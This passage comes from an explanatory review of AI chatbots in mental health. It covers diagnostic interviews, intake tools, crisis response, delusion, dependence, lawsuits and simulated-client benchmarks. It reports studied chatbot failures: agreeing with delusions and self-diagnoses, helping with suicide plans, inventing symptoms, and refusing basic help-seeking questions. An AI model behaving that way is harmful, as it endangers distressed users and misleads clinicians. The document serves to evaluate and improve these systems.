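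In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) used their system, PsyCIDRA, to interview 101 adult volunteers in Iran. One model conducts the interview, with access to private notes and ICD-11, and another reads the transcript and suggests up to three disorders or none. Two psychologists also read the transcripts. They found enough evidence to suggest a disorder in 43 and withheld a diagnosis in the other 58.

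On the same transcripts, PsyCIDRA's diagnostic model put the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 of the 43 cases where they gave one, and a plainly prompted model did so in 26. The difference was larger in the 58 cases where the psychologists withheld a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA also withheld one in 39 of these, and the plainly prompted model did so in 27. However, the psychologists never met the participants, so if the interviewer did not ask about mania, the psychologists and the diagnostic model lacked the same evidence and could make the same mistake.

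An earlier system, TalkToAlba, interviewed 303 people about nine disorders. In Purohit and Heuer's summary of the study, the AI identified true cases more consistently than standard questionnaires did. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a case counted as true if the participant reported an earlier diagnosis from a clinician. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date.

### What carries over from general medicine

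The results are more impressive in general medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. This was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

A psychiatric interviewer can also choose each question to distinguish between the remaining explanations, so the approach carries over to psychiatry, though the accuracy does so less well. For a client with low mood, such a system might be most useful for spotting a possible physical cause and suggesting a thyroid test.

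But the journal's cases have a known answer, often one that a test can confirm. In psychiatry, a diagnosis is usually checked against another clinician's judgement, and the right answer may be that an unhappy person has no disorder. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that, even in general medicine, models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the plausible ones.

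### Sorting patients at intake

Intake tools collect information before a clinician's assessment. Limbic Access, the best-known example, is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. Limbic's *Free report for NHS Mental Health Services* claims that more than 300,000 patients have used it across 40% of these services.

Limbic Access is more like a guided form than an open conversation. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, patients type free text and use buttons and checkboxes, while the software infers the most likely diagnoses to decide what to ask. The tool also gives the PHQ-9 and questionnaires about anxiety and daily functioning. The clinician receives a report with the patient's risk level. If the patient reports an acute risk such as suicidal intent, the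 tool directs them to emergency services and alerts the clinic.

The clinician still carries out the assessment, which usually takes 30 to 45 minutes according to *Committee papers* from NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS. A health technology assessment in the database of INAHTA, an international network of assessment agencies, cites one study in which the tool shortened this appointment by 12.7 minutes. It also reports wider access, with odds ratios of 1.29 for Asian, 1.35 for Black and 2.95 for non-binary people.

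The same assessment found no relevant information on quality and accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Healthcare Digital's *Limbic Access chatbot saves time for mental health patients*, which reports that the tool predicts disorders with 93% accuracy. Nearly everyone who uses the tool has sought help for anxiety or depression, so even if the figure were right, we could infer little from it about the tool's accuracy in the general population.

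In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, NHS England objected to judging these tools by patients' recovery alone, calling it "an illogical and dangerous deduction" to infer accurate diagnosis from better outcomes. Average recovery could improve because people start treatment sooner, even if the tool sends some patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to therapy for general anxiety. To rule out such misdiagnoses, a service would have to compare the tool's suggestions with independent clinical diagnoses.

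### Why most positives can be false

A screening tool's usefulness also depends on how common the disorder is among its users. Suppose a chatbot screens 10,000 users for depression, and 500 of them (5%) have it. The tool has 85% sensitivity, so it flags 425 of the 500. It also has 85% *specificity*, meaning it correctly clears 85% of the 9,500 people without depression. It wrongly flags the other 15%, or 1,425 people.

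In total, the tool flags 1,850 people, of whom 425 have depression. That is about 23%. The general formula for positive predictive value is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same tool's PPV would be 71% if 30% of users had depression, as the questionnaire indicated in Lin's sample, and 85% if half did, as might happen in a specialist clinic. A developer who quotes accuracy from a clinic or a casebook for an app open to everyone therefore overstates how often a positive result is right.

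A negative result is much more reliable here. Only 75 of the 8,150 people the app cleared, just under 1%, have depression. But those 75 may be less likely to seek help if the app has told them they are fine.

A second, equally accurate check on the 1,850 people flagged would raise the PPV to about 63%, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the first check. A clinician who asks new questions might achieve this, but asking the same model again wouldn't, because it would tend to repeat its errors.

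### Accepting the client's own label

Many clients have already diagnosed themselves before anyone assesses them. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of psychologists surveyed had spoken with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. This widely quoted figure is not the share of patients who do so. The survey ran in April 2026, and only 6.3% of those invited completed it, so psychologists with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

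The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure: more than 52% of consumers have used AI for self-diagnosis. If KFF's poll is right, that can't describe the general public, because only 16% of the US adults polled had used AI for any mental-health information or advice in the past year.

A self-diagnosis can be correct, and it may bring someone to a clinic, but a model may accept it without checking. Suppose a client writes, "I'm bipolar, my mood changes ten times a day." Mania normally lasts at least a week and hypomania at least four days, so this description doesn't establish bipolar disorder. A sycophantic model might still offer advice on living with it. It would be better to ask what happened during the last high mood, how long it lasted and how much the client slept.

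A developer can test for this by giving the model the same account with the label, without it and with a different one. If the diagnosis changes with the label, the model is agreeing with the label rather than assessing the symptoms. As in the earlier test for sycophancy, some of the labels should be correct.

### Finding disorder in ordinary distress, and missing it elsewhere

Models also name disorders in people who may only be unhappy. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, the plain model suggested a disorder in 31 of the 58 cases where the psychologists suggested none. Lin's better raters flagged, on average, 35% of the people who reported few or no symptoms. They also tended to flag talkative people more often than those people's questionnaire scores predicted.

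Written rules may help a model diagnose more accurately. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) improved models' diagnoses by giving them decision trees from a DSM handbook (*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*). Developers should also make "no disorder" and "not enough information" ordinary answers in the output format, and test the model on many cases of grief, exam stress and heartbreak.

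The opposite mistake is to diagnose depression when something else explains the symptoms. A supportive conversation can easily omit the questions needed to detect past mania, concealed psychosis or physical illness. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 scenarios to provoke dangerous mistakes, some with a crisis hidden behind an ordinary physical complaint. The trained model failed to direct someone to urgently needed care in 12.9% of the scenarios, compared with 30.5% for the original model.

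A filter on the model's output can't catch these mistakes, because it can't check a question the model never asked. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a separate checklist that keeps the interview open until the model has covered the mandatory topics. For low mood, these would include suicide, past mania, unusual beliefs or voices, medicines, alcohol and drugs, and physical symptoms. Each topic needs an answer, even if it is that the client declined to discuss it.

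### Differences between groups

A model can be accurate on average and still be unfair to a group. In Lin's study, the difference between women's and men's self-reported depression was small and could have been due to chance. But scores from 14% of the raters showed a statistically significant sex difference, and for 16% the difference ran in the opposite direction from the self-reports. A clinic could therefore create or hide a gap between women and men by changing the model or the prompt.

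Limbic's figures on ethnicity show who gained access but don't measure whether the tool was equally accurate across ethnic groups. Schmidgall and colleagues tested only in English and followed US practice, so their results may not apply to clients who express distress through physical complaints or in idioms that the model takes literally.

Developers should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each sex, ethnic group and language, with enough people in each group for reliable estimates. Even if the AUCs are equal, the same threshold could miss far more people in one group than in another. Bilingual clinicians should check conversations held in the client's own language, since translation can remove the expressions that cause the errors.

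### Invented symptoms and unreliable scores

WundtGPT's summaries added symptoms that its clients never reported, and newer systems still sometimes do this. In the interviews with psychiatrists playing patients, graders found invented details in five of the original model's 60 interviews and one of the trained model's. If a diagnosis requires five symptoms, a single invented one can make a client with four appear to qualify.

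As a useful safeguard, PsyCIDRA's report format marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or not assessed. A developer could also require a quotation from the client beside every symptom marked "present" and have a program check that the quotation appears in the transcript. A person would still have to check that the quotation supports the summary.

Risk scores need to be checked for *calibration*, which means that the predicted risk matches how often people have the disorder. For example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk should have it. Language models' scores are often not calibrated, and people can mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as a precise number.

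Lin partly fixed the problem with a small local sample. He used 40 participants whose questionnaire results were known to choose a new threshold for each rater, so that each flagged about the right proportion of people. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Some disagreement remained because the threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them.

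Calibration based on one set of interviews can also fail on another. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error in the first set of interviews from its scores in a second set, the typical share of people flagged fell to 23%, although 34% had screened positive. A clinic should therefore check the scores on its own patients, and check them again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the transcription software.

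### When clinicians defer to the output

Leaving the final decision to a clinician, which is how developers often answer these concerns, only helps if the clinician looks for evidence the model missed. A fluent report that lists "generalised anxiety disorder" first may lead a busy clinician to ask about worry but not about trauma.

One therapist quoted on Limbic's website likes being able to focus on support "without worrying too much about missed information". This may be because the tool is good, but a therapist who was deferring to it would feel the same way. The 12.7 minutes saved could come from not retyping a form, which is harmless, or from asking fewer questions, which may not be. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) asks for more evidence on how these tools affect clinical decisions.

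In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026), 80% of psychiatrists were at least moderately worried that mental-health professionals aren't adequately trained in AI.

A service can measure how much clinicians defer to the model by inserting known errors into reports on practice cases and counting how many clinicians notice. It can reduce deference by having clinicians record their own impression before they see the model's suggestions. Lenz and colleagues' results suggest that this order could also help when a model is used to settle disagreements between two clinicians. In their statistical simulation, using a model this way gave more accurate ratings than choosing between the clinicians at random. But the clinicians had made their judgements independently, which they can't do once they have seen the model's suggestions.

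### The case for assistance

Human assessment has serious failings too, the most common being that people never receive it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide received minimally adequate treatment in 2021. Someone who describes months of poor sleep and hopelessness to a chatbot could learn that this is a recognised, treatable condition long before seeing a clinician. For that person, this benefit may outweigh the risk of a false alarm that leads to a 40-minute assessment, as long as the service has enough clinicians to assess everyone referred.

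Interviews by Purohit and Heuer suggested that people may also tell a model things they would find hard to say to a stranger. Clients may leave things out of a face-to-face history because they are ashamed, so a typed account of drinking or self-harm could be the most useful part of an intake report. But the disclosure isn't really voluntary unless the client knows who will read it.

The most defensible role for current models is to gather and organise the client's history. The model can ask about every diagnostic criterion, record the client's own words, and mark what is missing or contradictory. A clinician then examines the client, orders any tests and makes the diagnosis. A symptom summary gives the clinician something to check, unlike a bare label or a risk score of 2 out of 5. Even if the tool produces only a summary, regulators may still treat it as a medical device because it informs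 a diagnosis.

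## Supporting people in crisis, in delusion or at risk of dependence

A symptom summary helps only if a clinician reads it in time. Someone who is thinking about suicide, or who believes that strangers are sending them secret messages, needs a good reply now. Someone who has stopped talking to anyone except the chatbot is in less immediate danger, but may never reach a clinician.

### What a crisis asks of a helper

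A trained helper first has to notice the signs, which may be only hints, and then ask directly about suicide. Studies have not found that asking plants the idea. If the person says yes, the helper judges how urgent the danger is by asking about a plan, the means to carry it out, a time and whether anyone else is there. The helper stays calm and kind throughout. The helper then connects the person with someone who can act, such as a relative, a crisis line or the emergency services, and ideally stays until that has happened.

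*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an American expert group that listed threatening suicide and looking for ways to do it as signs that someone needs help at once. The group considered hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep less urgent, but still reasons to contact a mental-health professional.

Mental-health staff can also misjudge how urgent a client's situation is. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The analysis covers only people who died, so it doesn't show how often such judgements are wrong. The finding is still a good reason to agree on a next step even with a client who seems to be at low risk.

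*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the suicide-risk rubric mentioned earlier, tests most of these steps. A language model plays 100 people, 90 of whom have some degree of suicide risk. A model judge then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, covering whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Each of the five is rated separately, so a warm manner can't make up for failing to ask about risk. The judge reads only the chatbot's text, so an app that alerts a clinician in the background gets no credit for it.

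### Stigma and unsafe replies

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of models against clinical standards. It reviewed ten guidelines and therapy manuals. Under this guidance, therapists should not, among other things, stigmatise clients, enable suicidal thoughts or go along with delusions. The study then tested GPT-4o and several Llama models with a prompt that summarised the guidance.

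To measure stigma, Moore and colleagues described a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then asked the models questions from a US social survey, such as whether they would work closely with this person or expect them to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so for everyday troubles. Most of the models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a client. Even so, a developer should check whether its model responds more coldly or suspiciously when a client mentions one of these conditions.

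In the other experiment, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while every model did so less than 80% of the time. On the suicide messages, the models replied appropriately about 80% of the time. In one suicide message, the client had just lost a job and asked a factual question whose answer could help with planning a suicide. GPT-4o said it was sorry, recommended a mental-health professional and then answered the question.

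Chatbots offered to the public as therapists did worse, with about half of their replies appropriate. Each of the five received only ten messages, so one reply could change a chatbot's score by ten percentage points. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier.

A model can also fail by refusing too much, because a person who is refused when asking where to find help may not ask again. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of three chatbots by the research organisation RAND, in which Gemini wouldn't give even basic statistics on suicide and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. All three were fairly consistent on questions of very high or very low risk, but unpredictable on those in between.

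### Current models in an open crisis

When a user states the danger plainly, some current general chatbots do much better. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit suicide plan in the other half. The study tested the public versions of each product. GPT-5.4 acted as judge and flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that things were hopeless, discouraging contact with other people or helping with the plan.

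The judge found five or more harmful instances in 10% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GPT-5.5 and 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 77% for the companion app Replika and 83% for Grok 4.3. On Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, it was 85% for the "best friend", 87% for the "bully" and 93% for the "therapist".

Chatbots could reply harmfully even when they recognised the crisis. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of conversations but behaved harmfully in nearly as many. The companion apps listened without judgement fairly often, but referred people to crisis help far less often than the general chatbots did. When the person had a plan, the share of badly flawed conversations fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok.

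Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours, but a single model from the same developer as GPT-5.5 applied them. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between the safest products and the companion apps.

### When the signs are scattered

People often mention their troubles while asking about something else. To test how models respond to this, Peart and colleagues wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user wants help with everyday tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with what is in the cupboard. They added five remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The remarks suggesting depression concerned sleep, appetite, concentration, motivation and avoiding people. The five remarks came either all in the last message or one at a time, every fifth turn.

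Three mental-health support workers in London helped write the nine scenarios, and two of them set the minimum acceptable reply for each. These minimums ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the danger first. The table shows how often the models' last reply met or exceeded the minimum, over more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs scattered | Suggested any support, signs scattered |
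|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers expected nearly the same reply in both versions. GPT-5.5 recognised almost every open crisis in Liao and colleagues' test. Here it usually mentioned support, but very rarely as firmly as the workers wanted. A developer who tests only explicit statements would miss this weakness.

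The results probably exaggerate how often the models ignored the user. Only the last reply counted, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor at turn 16. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions, safety filters and memory that finished products add. Replies that were stronger than necessary still passed, so a model could have done well by treating everyone as an emergency. The judge was a Claude model, but it agreed closely with a human rater on 80 replies, so bias toward Claude models is unlikely to explain such large differences.

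Peart and colleagues suggest the developers' rules may matter. In their guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for. The researchers didn't test this explanation, which would be easy to do by giving one model each rule in turn.

Teenagers, too, may only hint that they are at risk. In simulated conversations, *SAFE-Teen* (2026) found that telling chatbots they were talking to a teenager cut safety failures from 43.3% to 24.9%. Even with this prompt, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

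### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

A model can overlook a warning sign in a long conversation because it bases each reply on everything said so far. By the twentieth turn, a remark about not sleeping may be ten words among several thousand, most of them about everyday topics such as dinner. The model's own earlier replies also influence the next one, so after nineteen replies to practical questions in a cheerful tone, the twentieth is likely to be cheerful too. Safety training may do little to correct this if it uses mostly short conversations. Some products also drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long.

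OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which models were worse at flagging suicidal statements that appeared later in a therapy transcript. Their own experiment shows that scattering has an effect separate from length, since both versions had 21 turns.

However, Moore and colleagues found that models replied slightly better when the test message followed part of a real therapy session with a client who had the same symptom. Seeing the symptom discussed earlier may have helped the model recognise it in the message. A long conversation about suicidal thoughts may therefore be safer than an equally long one about recipes in which the user mentions such thoughts twice.

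One remedy is to have a second model reread everything the client has written. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, three assistants intervened appropriately in 50% of five-turn conversations, but in 87.5% of cases when they received the same messages in a single prompt. The comparison is unfair because that prompt also told them to consider all the earlier statements, but a developer would want a second model to do the same.

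*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a separate safety layer that looks for risk across turns. Across 264 unsafe conversations, the layer first detected the danger at the same turn as human annotators 55% of the time, and differed from them by about one turn on average. Such a layer still needs somewhere to send the client once it detects a risk.

Developers report large improvements in their models. Anthropic measured appropriate replies in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm with Claude Opus 4.5, up from 56% with Opus 4.1. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental-health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to distress. These efforts focus on danger that users express openly, as do laws in California and New York that require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

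### Delusion and mania

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. Arguing with it rarely works, and agreeing with it makes it worse. A good helper responds to the person's fear without confirming the belief, asks about sleep and safety, and tries to get the person assessed soon. If the person is becoming manic, the helper also encourages them to sleep and to put off large decisions.

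Suppose a woman who has hardly slept for four days writes that the number plates outside her flat contain messages for her. The chatbot replies that this is a striking pattern and asks what the messages say. She feels understood, so she looks for more of them and reports back. The chatbot's memory feature records that she receives messages through number plates, and the chatbot treats this as fact in the next conversation. By four in the morning, she has a detailed theory, has lost another night's sleep, and hasn't discussed the theory with anyone who would doubt it.

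*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes several theories that would fit this example. In one, the chatbot's agreement strengthens the belief, and the user's stronger statements then shape its later replies. The user may also start to rely on the chatbot to check what is real, or make it part of the delusion. Its constant availability could add to the danger if the user sleeps less and spends less time with other people.

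The models that Moore and colleagues tested handled delusions worst. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to them about 45% of the time. One message came from a client who believed they were already dead. Every model asked to hear more, and none told the client that they were alive. A therapist might also want to hear more before questioning the belief. But Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, went further and sympathised with the client's difficult feelings "after passing away".

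The same models almost always replied well to a single message from someone with mania, but in longer conversations mania was one of the most dangerous conditions. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) combined five vulnerabilities with six aims to create 30 kinds of simulated user. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. The aims included getting the chatbot to agree, to approve a risky act or to play down the problem. Each kind of user talked to each of nine models three times, for up to ten turns, which gave 810 conversations. A model judge scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

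Concerning behaviour was most severe with users who had psychosis or mania and least severe with those who had OCD. It also tended to increase during the conversation, most quickly with users who had psychosis or mania. For example, a chatbot might welcome a user's new energy at first, then a few turns later help with a plan that leaves no time for sleep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

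Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, so it may have had an advantage in replying to them. Scores from Claude and GPT judges correlated at 0.9, so the ranking is less likely to depend on the choice of judge. The simulated users were meant to draw out bad replies, and the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that when researchers replaced one concerning reply near the start of a conversation, the following replies were also safer, and the benefit lasted for five turns. Developers may therefore do more good by checking the first few replies than by waiting for an obvious emergency.

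OpenAI reports that GPT-5 follows the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania in 93% of its internal tests, up from 27%. Peart and colleagues object that the distress in these tests is clearly stated. Diel and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark in which chatbots reinforced subtly expressed delusions more than obvious ones, so a high score on obvious cases may be a poor guide to how a model responds to someone whose delusion is just beginning.

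News reports and lawsuits describe people whose delusions appeared or worsened while they were using a chatbot heavily. Nobody knows how often the chatbot was a cause. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has big ideas, so the episode could lead to heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot played no part in its onset. The chatbot could also have worsened an existing episode or delayed treatment, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of these happened.

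Researchers have hardly begun to separate them. Diel and colleagues found only seven papers mainly about chatbots and psychosis, of which six were theoretical and one tested chatbots on simulated messages. They recommend studying the chat histories of people who have had delusions. Comparing the dates of the messages with those of the first symptoms would at least show which came first.

### Dependence

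A counsellor expects the relationship to end. Sessions last a fixed time, the client tries things out between sessions, and the counsellor takes an interest in who else the client can turn to. A chatbot is available all night without an appointment, so a client can return to it whenever they feel anxious.

Repeated reassurance can be harmful even when every reply is kind. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a person with OCD who asks for reassurance about contamination. The answer brings relief, which encourages the person to ask again and strengthens the habit that treatment would try to break. Someone who fears abandonment may similarly keep asking whether the chatbot really cares. In the simulations, concerning behaviour rose early and sharply when users wanted this kind of closeness.

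In a four-week experiment on chatbot use and loneliness, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. According to Diel and colleagues, these assignments had no significant effect. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence.

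The study didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot. It is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, but lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. A later study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time supports this explanation. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents' wish to escape their problems partly accounted for the link.

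Both could still be true if lonely people turn to chatbots and then see less of their friends. Two points in time may be too few to detect such a slow effect. Zhao and colleagues, whose study the background section mentioned, found that deactivating AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

Flattery seems to make reliance more likely. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, in which those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became almost as willing to ask it for personal advice as close friends and family. A model that often agrees with the user is pleasant to consult, and friends may seem difficult by comparison.

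It is hard to say how many people are dependent on chatbots, because researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires adapted from those on smartphone or internet addiction. One survey classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as mildly to moderately dependent, but that figure probably includes many people who just like the product. Diel and colleagues point out that no one has checked these questionnaires against clinical assessments, and that some don't separate emotional attachment from relying on a chatbot for work.

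Some people, though, become strongly attached. When a companion app called Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. A developer whose clients return every day should therefore plan how to tell them about a closure, or about a new model that will talk differently.

In 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and later that year it made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests. Users can easily dismiss a reminder. For a counselling model, a better test is to read a month of one client's conversations in order and check whether other people come up more or less often over the month, and whether the model encouraged the client to contact any of them. The model should also make it easy to end a conversation. In interviews that Peart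 and colleagues cite, some users said the chatbot's follow-up questions drew them back to the same worries and made it hard to stop.

### Other harms, and how common they are

Brown University's *New study* (2025) describes how Iftikhar and colleagues used practitioners' experience to identify 15 ways in which model counsellors break the profession's ethical standards. These include handling crises poorly, but also less dramatic failures such as ignoring a client's circumstances, dominating the conversation, discriminating and creating a false sense of empathy. A human counsellor who did these things could face a complaint to a professional body. Reviewers can use the list to decide what to look for in a transcript, but not to estimate how often these problems occur.

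Diel and colleagues' review, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, has the same limitation on a larger scale. It covers 119 papers and names 22 kinds of harm, including false information, breaches of privacy and the sudden loss of a service. These harms are drawn from 32 theory and opinion papers, and several appear in only one paper. Of the 29 studies that tested or examined chatbots as mental-health support, 18 used invented messages, which can show that a bad reply is possible but not how it affects a person. The reviewers conclude that nobody knows how often most of these harms occur or how badly they affect people. They also deliberately left out research on benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

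OpenAI can best estimate how many people are at risk, because it can examine its users' conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Belli and colleagues put the number of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent at 1.2 million a week, which implies that about 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

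These figures come from OpenAI's own detection software, and no outsider has verified them. Rare conditions are also hard to count, for the reason given in the section on diagnosis. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and the software finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 25 people in every 10,000, and the estimate would be 0.25% instead of 0.15%. The software could also miss everyone who only hints at suicide, which would make the estimate too low.

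The figures also do not measure harm. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, so some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have them in any week. A developer can use the shares to work out how many people need a good reply, but not how many got one or were worse off for asking.

Some people say a chatbot helped them through a crisis. In late 2025, the charity Mental Health UK polled 2,000 adults, of whom 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Among these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In an older survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, which Moore and colleagues cite, some reported that the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

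People can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, so neither the 20% nor the 9% measures its effect. The poll also leaves out anyone who died. Still, these answers are a reason not to make a model end the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide. For someone who has nobody else awake to talk to, a model that keeps talking with them while they contact a crisis line may be much safer than one that gives a phone number and refuses to continue.

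### The lawsuits over deaths

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after using Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that a chatbot on the service had encouraged him. The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and in 2025 the judge declined to rule that it was. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

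The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Another lawsuit, reported in March 2026, alleges that Gemini drove a man to attempt an attack on others and then to kill himself. In their August 2026 review, Diel and colleagues wrote that no court had yet ruled on whether the allegations in such cases were true.

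Research papers sometimes present allegations as established facts. Liao and colleagues write that the BBC "documented" a boy whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, but the headline they cite attributes the claim to the boys' mothers. The chat logs may well support the mothers, but a court would still have to decide whether the company should have foreseen the danger and whether a safer reply would probably have prevented the death. It may also have to decide whether the US law that protects websites from liability for users' posts covers text written by a model, a question no court had ruled on by October 2025.

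## Testing whether a counselling model helps people

To find out whether a counselling model usually helps, researchers have to compare many people who use it with similar people who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers tend to start by testing the model on simulated clients and then ask experts to read transcripts. These steps can reveal a bad model before any client uses it, but they can't show that anyone got better.

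### Simulated clients

Making a simulated client realistic takes a lot of work. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, started from more than 1,500 case reports that Chinese counsellors had published with their clients' consent, and selected 500 clients with a wide range of problems and personalities. GPT-4o turned each report into a profile of the client's health, family, history and current worries. Ten psychologists then talked to the simulated clients, played by Qwen2.5-Max, and their feedback became rules for each client's behaviour. Under one rule, a distrustful client stubbornly rejects suggestions at first and reveals helplessness only later. The system checks each message from the client against that client's rules and rewrites it until it complies.

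The counselling model being tested talks to these clients, which are also language models. GPT-4o then scores the conversations using three established questionnaires, which cover the working relationship, empathy and counselling skill. The empathy questions come from an inventory that Barrett-Lennard wrote for clients to fill in, so GPT-4o answers them on the client's behalf.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on all three, with 4.39 out of 5 for skill. The two models trained for counselling had the lowest skill scores: 3.45 for MeChat, from the SMILE project, and 3.52 for CPsyCounX, from the project that rebuilt conversations from case reports. A general Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 3.72. The specialised models may have started from weaker general ones, but a developer can't assume that training on counselling conversations produces a better counsellor.

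Most of the models avoided pointing out contradictions in what clients said. They also did worse with clients who were distrustful, unmotivated or emotionally unstable. For example, they kept telling unstable clients to calm down, and the conversation stalled.

In *Ψ-Arena* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight models each counselled 100 simulated clients, with profiles drawn from PsyQA, for 25 exchanges. GPT-4o played the clients and then scored each conversation from the viewpoints of the client, a supervisor and the counsellor. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an overall pass rate of 84% with a prompt describing the counsellor's role and 37% with a general prompt. But it defines an overall pass as passing on all three scales, and Claude passed on the supervisor's scale only 47% of the time, so the 84% can't be an overall pass rate by that definition.

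The paper also reports that feedback improved performance by up to 141%. GPT-4o told each model where it had lost marks, the model went through the same conversation again and revised its replies, and GPT-4o scored the result. GLM-4-Plus's pass rate rose from 39% to 94%. Because the models were retested on conversations they had already received feedback on, these gains don't show that they would do better with a new client.

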